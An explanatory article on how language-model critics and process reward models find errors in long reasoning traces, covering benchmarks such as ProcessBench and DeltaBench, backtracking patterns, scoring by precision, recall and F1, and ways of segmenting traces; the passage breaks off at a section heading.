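# Finding errors in the long reasoning traces of other reasoning models

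## Long reasoning traces and the task of the critic

Since late 2024, AI companies have released language models that write out long reasoning before they answer a question. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are the best-known early examples. A *reasoning-trained model* usually learns to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach a good result. The reasoning can run to many thousands of words. It contains mistakes, some of which the model later corrects and some of which end up in the answer.

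Few people have the time to check a long reasoning trace line by line, or the skill to do so on hard problems. An alternative is to have a second language model read the trace and report any errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) places this task within scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems on work that most people would struggle to judge unaided.

### Trace and final response

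A reasoning-trained model outputs a *trace*, which contains all of its working, followed by a *final response*, which is a short, orderly solution. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, which was asked whether a sine wave that is zero outside a short interval has an imaginary Fourier transform. In the trace, the model restates the question, recalls some definitions, breaks an exponential into sine terms, goes back to the formula for the signal and then starts again with "Wait, if the function is odd". The final response covers the same material in numbered steps, without the backtracking.

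The model generates the trace and then the final response, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The trace is part of the input when the model generates the final response, so a mistake in the trace can carry over into the response, although the model can also leave it out.

Zou and colleagues describe two differences between a trace and a final response. In a trace, the model revisits earlier steps, tries other paths and revises its assumptions, which it rarely does in a final response. Neighbouring passages of a trace are also less coherent with each other, since each tends to deal with a local matter. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) sorts the segments of traces into six kinds: initial planning, exploration, pursuing a path, verification, finding errors, and backtracking, which means withdrawing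 a claim or leaving an approach. A conventional worked solution consists almost entirely of pursuing a path to its end.

Researchers tested earlier critics on conventional solutions of that sort. ProcessBench, which appeared in December 2024, became the standard test. It holds 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open Qwen and Llama models, to mathematics problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. The solutions average five to nine steps, depending on the problems' difficulty. A *step* is a small unit of text, usually the text between two blank lines, but Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide the solutions so that each step held one complete move in the argument. ProcessBench is still in use, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports results on it.

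Commercial providers often hide a model's reasoning trace but still charge for it, as *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) describes. On two competition problems, a Claude Sonnet model at a low effort setting produced 755 and 1,627 billed tokens, but the visible reply was only a short statement of the answer. A critic outside the company would have had almost nothing to examine. Published research on finding errors in traces therefore relies on models with visible traces, such as DeepSeek-R1.

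### How long the traces are

The same model can produce short or long output depending on its settings. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as many output tokens with extended thinking switched on.

Three sources give average output lengths for newer models on mathematics problems. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) covers OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems that ProcessBench also drew from. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) covers two school competitions, AIME and HMMT. Wang and colleagues used HorizonMath, their own set of 113 mostly unsolved research problems. The lengths include the final response as well as the trace, but the trace makes up most of the text.

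| Model | Problems | Average tokens per problem | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OlympiadBench | 6,700 | *Formula-One Prompting* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OlympiadBench | 17,600 | *Formula-One Prompting* |
| GPT-5, high effort | AIME 2025 | 13,000 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | AIME 2025 | 15,000 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | HMMT, February 2025 | 27,000 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
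| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | HorizonMath | 37,100 | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | HorizonMath | 80,300 | Wang and colleagues |

The OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench average just under nine steps. A critic of Gemini 2.5 Pro's output on problems from the same collection must read about 17,000 tokens.

The traces that most need a critic also tend to be the longest. Wang and colleagues compared token use in seven models, and all seven used more tokens on average in wrong attempts than in right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol Max averaged 39,900 tokens in wrong attempts and 18,400 in right ones. Harder problems probably account for part of the gap, since they lead to both longer attempts and more failures. But the pattern also appeared in a pair of problems of similar difficulty, where the open model GLM 5.1 used 13,776 tokens on a correct response and 53,593 on an incorrect one.

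### What the critic has to report

A critic's simplest task is to judge whether a whole trace is right or wrong. When the correct answer is already known, this can be done without a critic by checking the final answer against it, but that check reveals little about the reasoning. Zheng and colleagues report that, among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, human experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

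ProcessBench set a more exact task, which was to identify the first wrong step or declare that there is none. Zheng and colleagues chose the first error because it is debatable whether the steps after it count as wrong. If a step gives x as 2 when it should be 3, for example, the following lines may be correct algebra carried out on the wrong number. A critic that only has to find the earliest error doesn't need to judge those lines. Even this narrower task was hard for people. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions, and Zheng and colleagues kept a label only when three of at most five annotators agreed on it. They discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation.

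The first error in a long trace is less informative than the first error in a short solution. The model may correct it a paragraph later, and the mistake that ruins the answer may come ten thousand tokens after that, in a different approach. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore had critics list every wrong part of the traces in DeltaBench, their collection of 1,236 human-annotated traces.

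Listing every error is the hardest form of the task. A critic looking for the first error can stop when it finds one, but a critic listing them all must judge every part of the trace without knowing how many errors there are, and it is penalized for both missed errors and false alarms. It must also decide whether a step that builds on a mistake is itself wrong, and when a trace that has gone wrong becomes right again, which ProcessBench avoided. Researchers have adopted different rules on this, so a critic can read a trace correctly and still disagree with the labels.

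In tests by He and colleagues, the best critic, GPT-4-turbo, found at least one error in 69% of traces and the first error in 57%, but its F1 score for listing all the errors was only 41%. F1 is stricter than the other two measures, so the drop somewhat overstates how much harder it is to list every error.

How much detail is necessary depends on what the judgement is for. Zou and colleagues list three uses in the building and running of models:

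- **Filtering training data.** Developers often train small models on traces from larger ones and want to leave out the bad traces. Zou and colleagues scored 59,000 traces and kept the best 1,000. One number per trace is enough for this.
- **Rewards in training.** During reinforcement learning a judge can reward each step as well as the final answer. This takes a judgement for every step, and a wrong judgement teaches the model the wrong lesson.
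- **Choosing among answers.** A model writes several answers to one question and the judge picks the one with the highest score, a method known as Best-of-N. Again a single number will do, provided that it puts the answers in the right order.

A critic can also help human reviewers. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned to write critiques that helped human evaluators. A reviewer with a 30,000-token trace gains little from being told only that it contains an error. A list of places to look is far more useful, especially if each entry comes with a reason. A false entry wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, whereas a missed error may defeat the purpose of the check.

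### Prompted critics and process reward models

Two kinds of judge do this work. One is the *critic*, which from here on means a language model prompted to find errors in another model's reasoning. It needs no special training. It receives the problem, the reasoning divided into numbered parts, and an instruction that describes the task. It responds in ordinary text, normally discussing the parts and then listing the numbers of the wrong ones.

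In one ProcessBench example, the problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. A Qwen model's solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. Zheng and colleagues gave this solution to QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning-trained model. QwQ worked through the paragraphs in order, questioned the claim, tested it on an angle of 30°, found that the two cosines had opposite signs, and named that paragraph as the earliest error. The critique itself reads like a reasoning trace, including a "Wait a minute", and a reasoning-trained critic is as capable of false starts as the model it checks.

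A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution for correctness. It takes the problem and the steps as input and usually outputs one number per step, with no explanation. Zheng and colleagues built one from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. They replaced the part of the network that predicts the next token with one that classifies a step as right or wrong, then trained the modified model on PRM800K, a collection of human-labeled solution steps.

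A PRM outputs scores, which researchers must convert into a verdict. To judge a whole trace, they commonly average the step scores. To find the first error, they set a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, for instance, treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, and treats the solution as correct if there is no such step. To list every error, researchers can flag all the parts that score below the threshold. For the same PRM, a higher threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

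### How to score a critic

One example is enough to define the measures. Suppose a trace has 16 *sections*, the average in DeltaBench, where a section is a group of consecutive steps that deal with one sub-task. Sections 5, 9 and 12 are wrong. The critic flags sections 5, 7, 12 and 14, so it is right about two of them, 5 and 12.

*Precision* is the share of the flagged parts that are truly wrong. Here it is 2 out of 4, or 0.50. *Recall* is the share of the truly wrong parts that the critic flags, which is 2 out of 3, or 0.67. A critic can push up either one at the expense of the other. If it flagged all 16 sections, recall would be perfect and precision would fall to 0.19. *F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are reasonably high:

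F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57

Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute. The critic in the example judges 13 of the 16 sections correctly, finding two errors and leaving eleven sound sections unflagged. A critic that flagged nothing would also be right about 13 sections, but its recall would be zero.

*Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores computed for each trace. Suppose the same critic reads a second trace with one wrong section and flags only that section, which gives an F1 of 1.00. Its macro-F1 over the two traces is 0.79, whereas pooling the sections of both traces and computing a single F1 would give 0.67. Macro-F1 gives each trace equal weight, so a long trace full of errors cannot dominate the score. Averaging the F1 scores of separate traces also means that readers cannot calculate a published macro-F1 from the average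 precision and recall printed beside it.

*First-error accuracy* is the share of traces in which the critic finds the earliest wrong part. In the example the critic succeeds, because it flagged section 5. If it had flagged 7, 9, 12 and 14, its precision, recall and F1 would be the same, but it would have missed the first error. In practice the two measures tend to rank critics similarly. When He and colleagues ranked seven models by F1 and by first-error accuracy, the order was nearly the same, although DeepSeek-R1 fell from third place to fifth.

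Zheng and colleagues also report an "F1" for ProcessBench, but it is a different quantity, the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the right step and the share of sound solutions that it correctly clears. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in December 2024, the best result in their paper. It had to find at most one error in each short solution, whereas a macro-F1 of the same size on long traces would require a critic to find nearly all the errors with few false alarms.

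## What backtracking, abandoned attempts and repeated checks do to the reader

A critic reading a conventional worked solution can assume that every line is meant to support the answer. In a trace, a line may be a guess, part of an attempt that the model later drops, or a check on something much earlier, so the critic has to work out what each passage is for as well as whether it is true.

### Claims that the model takes back

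*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reproduces part of a trace in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked on a competition problem about divisibility. The model had reached an equation that could hold only if 17 divided 16. It wrote that the equation had no solution, then that this contradicted Hensel's lemma (a theorem that guaranteed one), and added "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps". It correctly traced the error to its expansion of (2 + 17t)⁴ + 1, where it had 16 as the constant term instead of 2⁴ + 1 = 17, but its final answer was still wrong.

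A critic that flags the "no solution" line has found a false statement, but the model dropped that statement almost at once. The error that caused it came earlier, in the expansion.

Some withdrawals affect much more of the trace. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek-R1 trace on a geometry problem that came with code for drawing the figure. At step 160 the model found that the coordinates in the code gave the whole triangle an area of 81, although the problem gave 288 as the area of one part. It concluded that the coordinates were only for drawing and started over. Any lengths or areas taken from those coordinates were wrong for the real triangle, but they no longer mattered to the answer. To judge those values correctly, a critic must connect them with a withdrawal that may come many steps later.

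That model's trace at least included an explanation of what had gone wrong. Chen and colleagues found that many traces restart with no explanation of why the previous attempt failed, so the critic has to work out how much of that attempt is still valid.

Other provisional claims are never withdrawn. In a trace about filling a 3 × 9 grid, the model took a formula from unnamed "references", wrote "Let's accept this for now", and eight steps later gave a wrong answer that relied on those references. When a provisional claim first appears, the critic can't tell whether the model will withdraw it or build on it, so it has to keep track of every such claim until the end of the trace.

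### What DeltaBench's annotators found

For DeltaBench, He and colleagues asked annotators to mark errors in reasoning traces and to record whether each section was useful, introduced a new strategy or contained a reflection that worked. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google released between November 2024 and January 2025.

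He and colleagues report that, on average, 27% of the sections were redundant, or about four in a typical trace of 16. QwQ had the largest share, at 30%. Annotators counted a section as useful if it could help lead to the right answer, so the redundant sections can include dead ends as well as repetition.

About 67.8% of the reflections were useless, meaning they did not lead to the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest share of effective reflections, and all the models did better in mathematics than in other subjects.

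The selection of traces probably makes both figures worse than they would be in ordinary use. Automatic checks judged roughly 65% of the models' approximately 16,000 traces correct, but He and colleagues sent the annotators the ones likely to contain errors. Few sections or reflections can lead to the right answer in a trace that never reaches it. However, He and colleagues say their analysis of reflections included correctly answered questions, so the bias may be smaller there.

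The most common errors varied by subject:

| Subject | Most common error types |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reasoning 25.3%, understanding 15.7%, calculation 15.4% |
| Programming | Reasoning 21.5%, symbols and formatting 16.7%, understanding 12.6% |
| Physics, chemistry and biology | Understanding 20.4%, knowledge 17.3%, reasoning 17.3% |
| General reasoning | Reasoning 43%, understanding 19% |

The types of error varied by model. Calculation errors made up 17.9% of QwQ's errors but only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's, whose largest category was reasoning errors, at 22.7%. Basic errors in calculation, syntax and format together made up about 25% of QwQ's errors and 23% of Gemini's.

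A critic can often confirm a calculation error from a line or two. It has to compare the passage with the original problem to find an error of understanding, and a reasoning error may depend on something many sections back. The critics that He and colleagues tested generally recognized calculation errors best, so a model that makes fewer of them may be harder to check, even though it is more reliable.

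### Checks that repeat the mistake

When a model checks a result by repeating the same reasoning, it will usually get the same result, whether or not that result is right. A critic can still mistake the check for independent confirmation.

*First Try Matters* (2025) studied what eight models do after first reaching a candidate answer, and reports that over 90% of their later reflections left the answer unchanged. Usually, less than 2% of the reflections corrected a wrong answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where there would be more errors to catch.

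Chen and colleagues studied the same stage in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ on mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ's checks corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. Both studies leave out repairs that a model makes before its first answer, such as the restart in the geometry problem, so they don't show that reflection is useless throughout a trace.

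Better checks seem possible. Chen and colleagues took 62 traces in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut each trace off just after that answer. They then prompted the model to diagnose its failure, consider alternatives and change its strategy. It reached the right answer in 43 cases. Some of these corrections might have happened on any second attempt, since the traces were picked because the first correction had failed. The researchers also found that MiniMax-M2, a newer model, monitored its own work more effectively.

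Repetition is sometimes useful. In one trace, the model wrote down two conditions that a solution had to meet, then discussed only the first. Restating both might have prevented the omission. Chen and colleagues found that restating and organizing earlier results took up a larger share of correct traces than of incorrect ones. In the few traces labelled by hand, however, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

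One study tested how many of a trace's steps were necessary by replacing a step with an incompatible one, having the model continue from there, and checking whether it still reached the right answer. Over ten problems, the average necessity score was 0.41 out of 1, and it rose to 0.88 after the less necessary steps were removed. A critic can't skip those steps in advance, because a repeated calculation may contain a new mistake.

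In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (January 2026), Wang, Song and colleagues tried to train models to reflect better. They had GPT-4o score the reflections in each trace from 0 to 10. Reflections that called a correct step wrong or confirmed a wrong one got the lowest scores. Those that repeated the same faulty logic, or pointed out an error without fixing it, got 3 to 5.

The training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four test sets from 58.5% to 65.1%. Its "effective reflection ratio" rose from 0.38 to 0.54. This ratio is the share of reflection keywords that appear in responses with a correct answer, so it goes up when the model gets more answers right, even if its reflections are no better.

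In a smaller test that gives more direct evidence, the researchers asked the model to critique and correct another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, it fixed one wrong answer and made two right ones wrong, while after training it fixed nine and made one right answer wrong. The trained model could solve many of these problems on its own, so some of the corrections may have depended little on reading the other model's work carefully.

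These studies define a good reflection differently, so their percentages are not comparable. Confirming a right answer does not count as a correction in *First Try Matters*, but it can raise the effective reflection ratio.

### Early repairs and late bursts

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi studied the pattern of backtracking in 6,000 traces, 100 for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Qwen3-8B generated the traces and then, with its thinking mode off, labelled each line as continuing, stalling, backtracking or exiting. The severity score was its confidence, on a scale up to 100, that a line was backtracking.

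This is a rough measure. In the samples the researchers looked at, high-scoring lines more often contained explicit reconsideration or contradiction, but there were no human labels to compare with the scores. A model could also be very confident that a trivial correction is backtracking.

Nearly all traces contained some moderate backtracking, which the researchers defined as a score of at least 20 to 40. In AIME 2024, it first appeared after about 2,000 words in correct traces and about 3,000 in wrong ones, so early backtracking was not a sign of failure.

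The difference came later in the trace. In the last twentieth, moderate backtracks made up 4–5% of lines in correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. Backtracks in wrong traces also tended to cluster. The researchers counted bursts of two or more backtracks, each starting within 500 words of the one before. Wrong traces averaged 4.7 to 4.8 bursts, and correct traces averaged 1.8 to 1.9. Wrong traces are longer and have more room for bursts, but length doesn't fully explain the pattern, because backtracks were also more common in wrong traces at the same relative position. The pattern held for other models and problem sets, though it was weaker on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions with shorter traces.

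To test whether this helped in practice, the researchers discarded suspicious traces and measured the accuracy of the rest. They compared rules based on backtracking with a simple limit on trace length.

| Traces kept | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | Discarded, 2024 | Discarded, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.2% | 64.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 12,000 words | 80.6% | 71.7% | 29.9% | 38.7% |
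| Up to 10,000 words | 82.9% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 50.0% |
| Up to 8,000 words | 71.9% | 54.4% | 49.9% | 61.5% |
| Chosen by bursts | 77.8% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 55.6% |
| Chosen by number of backtracks | 79.2% | 69.4% | 44.2% | 52.6% |

The burst rule did much better than the 8,000-word limit, which discards a similar share of traces. But a 10,000-word limit and a simple count of backtracks each matched or beat the burst rule while keeping more traces, so the clustering added little practical value for judging a finished trace.

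A length limit is less suitable for stopping a trace early, because it can't distinguish a trace that is going badly from one that needs more time. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore also tested a rule that used only the text written so far. When applied after 2,000 words, it discarded 22% of the AIME 2024 traces and 27% of the AIME 2025 traces. Accuracy among the remaining traces was 73.5% and 64.5%, almost the same as with no rule. When applied after 5,000 words, the rule lowered accuracy to 68.2% and 60.2%. The rule did far better than a fixed limit at the same point, but a 2,000-word limit discards nearly every trace.

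### Whether "wait" helps a critic

Reflection keywords such as "wait" are more common in wrong responses. In the 2026 training study, the 7-billion-parameter model originally got 55.6% of its AIME 2024 responses right, but those responses contained only 26% of its keywords, so the average wrong response had more than three times as many as the average right one. Much of that difference could be because wrong responses are longer.

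A single backtrack, abandoned attempt or repeated check is very weak evidence that a trace is wrong. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that about 55% of lines with a severity score between 60 and 70 came from wrong traces. They compare this with a baseline of 26.8%, which is the share of traces, not lines, that were wrong. Wrong traces are much longer, so they would contain well over 26.8% of the lines of any kind, and the real difference is smaller than this comparison suggests.

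The location of "wait" can also mislead the reader, because the word marks where a doubt appears in the trace, and the mistake, if there is one, is usually earlier. In the divisibility problem, the mistake was in the expansion. A critic could use the word as a cue to look back at the work being doubted, but it would still have to check passages where no doubt appears.

There is some evidence that such phrases can sway a model's judgement directly. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. Even without such a phrase, DeepSeek-R1 tended to favour the second answer. On one set of questions, it was 85% accurate when the better answer came second and 60% accurate when it came first. When the researchers inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers, DeepSeek models shifted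 further towards the second. These included DeepSeek-V3, which is not primarily a reasoning-trained model, so the effect may come from DeepSeek's training data more generally.

Choosing between two answers is a different task from finding errors in a trace, and the order of the answers had little effect on DeepSeek-R1's choices on factual questions in mathematics. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also reports contrary evidence on bias in general, finding that judges that reason before deciding seem better able to disregard an answer's length and position. A more direct test would be to delete the "waits" from a trace, leave the mathematics unchanged, and see whether the critic flags different sections.

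## Cutting a trace into parts that can be judged

Researchers cut a trace into numbered parts before anyone judges it, so that annotators and critics can give an error's location as a part number and a program can compare their answers. If they quoted the text instead, a critic might quote the faulty sentence and an annotator the sentence before it, or the whole paragraph, and someone would have to decide whether they had found the same error. A critic that only judges whether the whole trace is wrong doesn't need it divided.

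Researchers also calculate precision and recall from these parts, so where they cut the trace affects what annotators label, what the critic reads and what the final score means.

### Blank lines

Most published work cuts a trace at each blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study in which several language models judge a trace together. The method takes little compute, gives the same result every time and leaves the text unchanged.

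Blank lines may be reasonable places to cut a trace. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, cite PRM800K, the collection of human-labelled steps, as a sign that paragraph breaks often match the points where the reasoning moves to a new subgoal. They add that few researchers have tested this directly. PRM800K also dates from 2023, before reasoning-trained models, so its solutions are tidier than those models' traces.

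Models use blank lines to separate ideas, but also to lay out equations, code and lists of cases. Suppose a model writes "Substituting gives:", then the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, then "so x is 2 or 3.", then "Now check both values.", with a blank line after each. Cutting at every blank line produces four steps. The first contains no claim to check, and the equation is separated from the conclusion that depends on it. If a model mostly uses single line breaks, the same method may produce a few enormous steps.

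Wang and colleagues cut only at blank lines that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. In the example, this leaves two steps, the derivation and the check. They argue that the rule handles code and multi-line algebra better. But models often end an equation without a full stop, and the rule then joins the next paragraph to it, even if that paragraph starts something new. The rule also doesn't help with single line breaks. Wang and colleagues treat it as a stopgap and say that a model trained specifically for segmentation would be better.

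Wang and colleagues' rule still produces short steps. They applied it to 1,920 traces in which Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia, worked on AIME 2026 problems, and got 295,453 steps, or about 154 per trace, averaging 85 tokens each. Few annotators could judge 154 steps carefully, and many of the steps would not be worth judging.

### Words that signal a new attempt

Another method looks for words that suggest a change of direction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used it to study whether a model's internal activations reveal that an answer is correct. A trace often contains several candidate answers before the final one, and the researchers wanted each part to contain one of them. They did this in four stages:

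1. They split the trace at blank lines.
2. They started a new chunk at each paragraph that contained a keyword such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively", and added the following paragraphs to it until the next keyword.
3. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the candidate answer in each chunk, if there was one, and compare it with the correct answer.
4. They merged each chunk that had no answer with the nearest chunk that had one.

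The label on a chunk shows whether its candidate answer is right, but not where an error is. A long chunk with a wrong answer may contain only one bad line, and a chunk with a right answer may contain a mistake that didn't affect the answer. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave every paragraph the label of its chunk, to see how early the activations could be used to predict whether the coming answer would be right. That makes sense for prediction, but if the labels were used to locate errors, they would mark as wrong all the sound paragraphs that came before the mistake.

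Cutting a trace at keywords such as "wait" may help with error detection, because it tends to leave a mistake in one part and its correction in the next. But a list of keywords that suits one model may miss the phrases another tends to use.

### Equal lengths

Researchers can also ignore the content and cut after a fixed number of tokens. This works however the model lays out its text, and no part is much longer than the others. But *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these cuts often break up equations or land in the middle of a sentence in which the model is reconsidering something. If an error straddles a cut, it is unclear which part an annotator should mark.

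Yang and colleagues cut traces at paragraph breaks, then merge neighbouring paragraphs until each segment has between 160 and 480 tokens. In training, the segments mark the points where a model tries several continuations of the same reasoning. The same procedure would suit a critic that needed parts of similar size, but it doesn't check whether merged paragraphs deal with the same thing.

### Sections chosen by a language model

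For DeltaBench, He and colleagues wanted each part to cover one sub-task, such as analysing the problem, checking a calculation or summing up. They first cut the trace into steps at blank lines. GPT-4 then identified the first and last step of each section and wrote a brief summary of it. The researchers divided any section with more than 50 steps again. The finished traces have between 2 and 53 sections, averaging about 276 tokens each.

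The main reason for grouping steps into sections was to spare annotators from reviewing every step. Many steps were too small to judge separately or added little to the reasoning. Even with sections, annotation cost about $15 per trace, or roughly $18,500 in total, with three annotators and two reviewers for each trace.

For each wrong section, the annotators also noted the step where the error first appeared, explained the error and gave a correction. The critics, however, had to identify wrong sections, and the published scores are based on sections.

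Wang and colleagues raise two objections to using a language model as the segmenter. The model may cut the same trace differently each time, and it may change the wording while inserting the markers. If the wording changes, a critic could flag an error that the original model never made, or miss one that the segmenter removed.

DeltaBench's procedure should largely avoid changing the wording, since GPT-4 only chose step numbers and the researchers could keep the steps as they were. Inconsistent cuts are also less of a problem in a benchmark, where everyone uses the same saved sections. They matter more when someone uses a critic on new traces. If the segmenter runs again and moves a boundary, the critic may place the same error in a different section.

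### Comparisons of the methods

The methods produce very different numbers of parts. The table applies the sizes given above to a trace of 13,000 tokens, about the average for Nemotron on AIME 2026. It also includes the 2,048-token windows that Gwak and colleagues tested. The numbers are rough, partly because models divide text into tokens differently.

| Method | Tokens per part | Parts in a 13,000-token trace |
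|---|---|---|
| Blank lines after the end of a sentence | 85 on average | 154 |
| Paragraphs merged to a set length | 160 to 480 | 27 to 81 |
| Sections chosen by GPT-4 | 276 on average | 47 |
| Fixed windows | 2,048 | 7 |

In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) split up traces that models wrote in response to harmful requests. They compared automatic segmenters based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, with ones based on a large language model. They found that the BERT-based methods missed subtle shifts in the purpose of the reasoning, so they chose GPT-4o, which divided each trace into chunks and labelled each chunk with one of six purposes, such as working out what the user wants or providing harmful content.

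GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators 89.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.845, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and conclude that GPT-4o segments traces about as well as experts do. This is encouraging for using models to divide traces into sections in general. But a model can make an algebra mistake without any change of purpose, so a segmenter that spots such changes well won't necessarily isolate errors.

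Gwak and colleagues more directly compared splitting traces at blank lines, at keywords and into fixed windows. They had three small reasoning-trained models answer problems from three 2025 mathematics competitions, with five traces per problem. For each part of a trace, they averaged the model's entropy, or its uncertainty about the next token. They counted the sudden jumps in entropy between neighbouring parts and calculated how much entropy varied over the whole trace.

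When traces were split into steps at blank lines, those with few jumps and high overall variance tended to be correct. To test whether this depended on how the traces were cut, the researchers picked the traces with the fewest and the most jumps for each problem and compared the accuracy of the two sets. They repeated this with the highest and lowest variance. Three models and three competitions give nine comparisons for each measure, and the table shows how many went in the expected direction.

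| Method | Fewest jumps more accurate than most | Highest variance more accurate than lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Keywords such as "wait" | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9, with 2 ties |
| Windows of 2,048 tokens | 0 of 9, with 9 ties | 8 of 9 |

Gwak and colleagues conclude that their findings hold when traces are cut in other ways. The counts only partly support this. With keyword cuts, high variance was hardly a useful sign, and with fixed windows, the number of jumps made no difference to accuracy.

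The nine ties probably have a mathematical cause. The researchers counted a change in entropy as a jump only if it was more than three standard deviations from the average change. In a set of ten or fewer numbers, no number can be that far from the average. A trace therefore needs at least eleven changes to contain a jump, which requires twelve windows, or more than 22,500 tokens. Any shorter trace has no jumps, regardless of the quality of its reasoning.

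These comparisons are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a single answer changes the accuracy by about three percentage points. The results for keywords and windows also come from one run each, while those for blank lines are averages of three runs.

Also, the experiment measures how well a signal picks out traces with correct answers, rather than how well it detects errors. None of the studies discussed here measures how many errors the same critic finds in the same traces when only the cuts change. The effect of segmentation on error detection is therefore inferred from the faults of each method and the arithmetic of scoring.

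### How the size of a part changes the score

Suppose a trace has 40 steps, and a segmenter groups them into 8 sections of 5. Step 18 is wrong, but a critic flags step 17. At the step level, the critic has missed the error and raised a false alarm, so its F1 is 0. At the section level, its F1 is 1, because steps 17 and 18 are both in section 4.

The table compares this with other cases. Section 4 contains steps 16 to 20, section 5 contains steps 21 to 25, and section 7 contains step 33.

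| Wrong steps | Steps the critic names | F1 by step | F1 by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 21 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 16, 18, 19 | 18 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 16, 18, 19, 33 | 16, 18, 19 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 18 | All 40 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

If a trace is cut into larger parts, a critic that places an error one step away from its true location will usually still get credit. In this trace, both steps are in the same section for 32 of the 39 pairs of neighbouring steps. The critic won't get credit if the error is just across a boundary, as with steps 20 and 21.

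Scoring by section can also lower a critic's recall. In the fourth case, the critic finds three of the four wrong steps, but all three are in one section and count only once. The step it misses is the only error in section 7, so its recall falls from 75% by step to 50% by section.

Larger parts also make a random guess more likely to be right. If one step is wrong, a critic that picks a step at random has a 1 in 40 chance of naming it, but a 1 in 8 chance of picking a step in the right section. A critic may also name the right section for the wrong reason, by objecting to a sound step near the real mistake. A score based on section numbers would count that as correct, though a reader could check the critic's explanation.

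GPT-4-turbo's F1 of 41% on DeltaBench is a section-level score. The model would probably have scored lower if it had to name the exact steps, since it would have had more ways to be slightly wrong. But the fourth case shows that the score wouldn't necessarily fall. Researchers could test whether it does on DeltaBench, at least for the first error in each section, because the annotators recorded the step where that error appeared.

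Judges seem to disagree about exactly which steps contain errors. When Wang and colleagues combined the judgements of several models on 200 human-labelled solutions, recall was 63–88% if one model's vote was enough to flag a step, but only 38–63% if more than half of the models had to name the same step. These figures don't show whether the models placed the same error in neighbouring steps or found different errors.

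Whether it is better to judge sections or single steps depends on how the result will be used. A human reviewer directed to a 276-token section can read all of it and find the mistake, so it matters little if the critic is off by one step. In reinforcement learning with a reward for every step, the same error penalizes a sound step and rewards a faulty one.

Error rates have the same problem as F1. Wang and colleagues warn that rates per step depend on how finely the segmenter cuts. In the Nemotron traces, the judging models flagged 8,711 of the 295,453 steps, or 2.9%. If Wang and colleagues had joined the steps in pairs, the rate could have been as high as 5.9% with the same reasoning and flags.

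The word "step" can refer to a whole section of a trace. When Wang and colleagues tested their system on DeltaBench, they treated each annotated section as one step, so their step-level results on that benchmark are section-level results.

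## Which steps count as wrong when the trace corrects itself

After dividing a trace into steps, researchers need a rule for labelling each step right or wrong. The rules differ mainly in how they label the steps after a mistake, where the model may build on the mistake, correct it or switch to another method.

### The first-error convention

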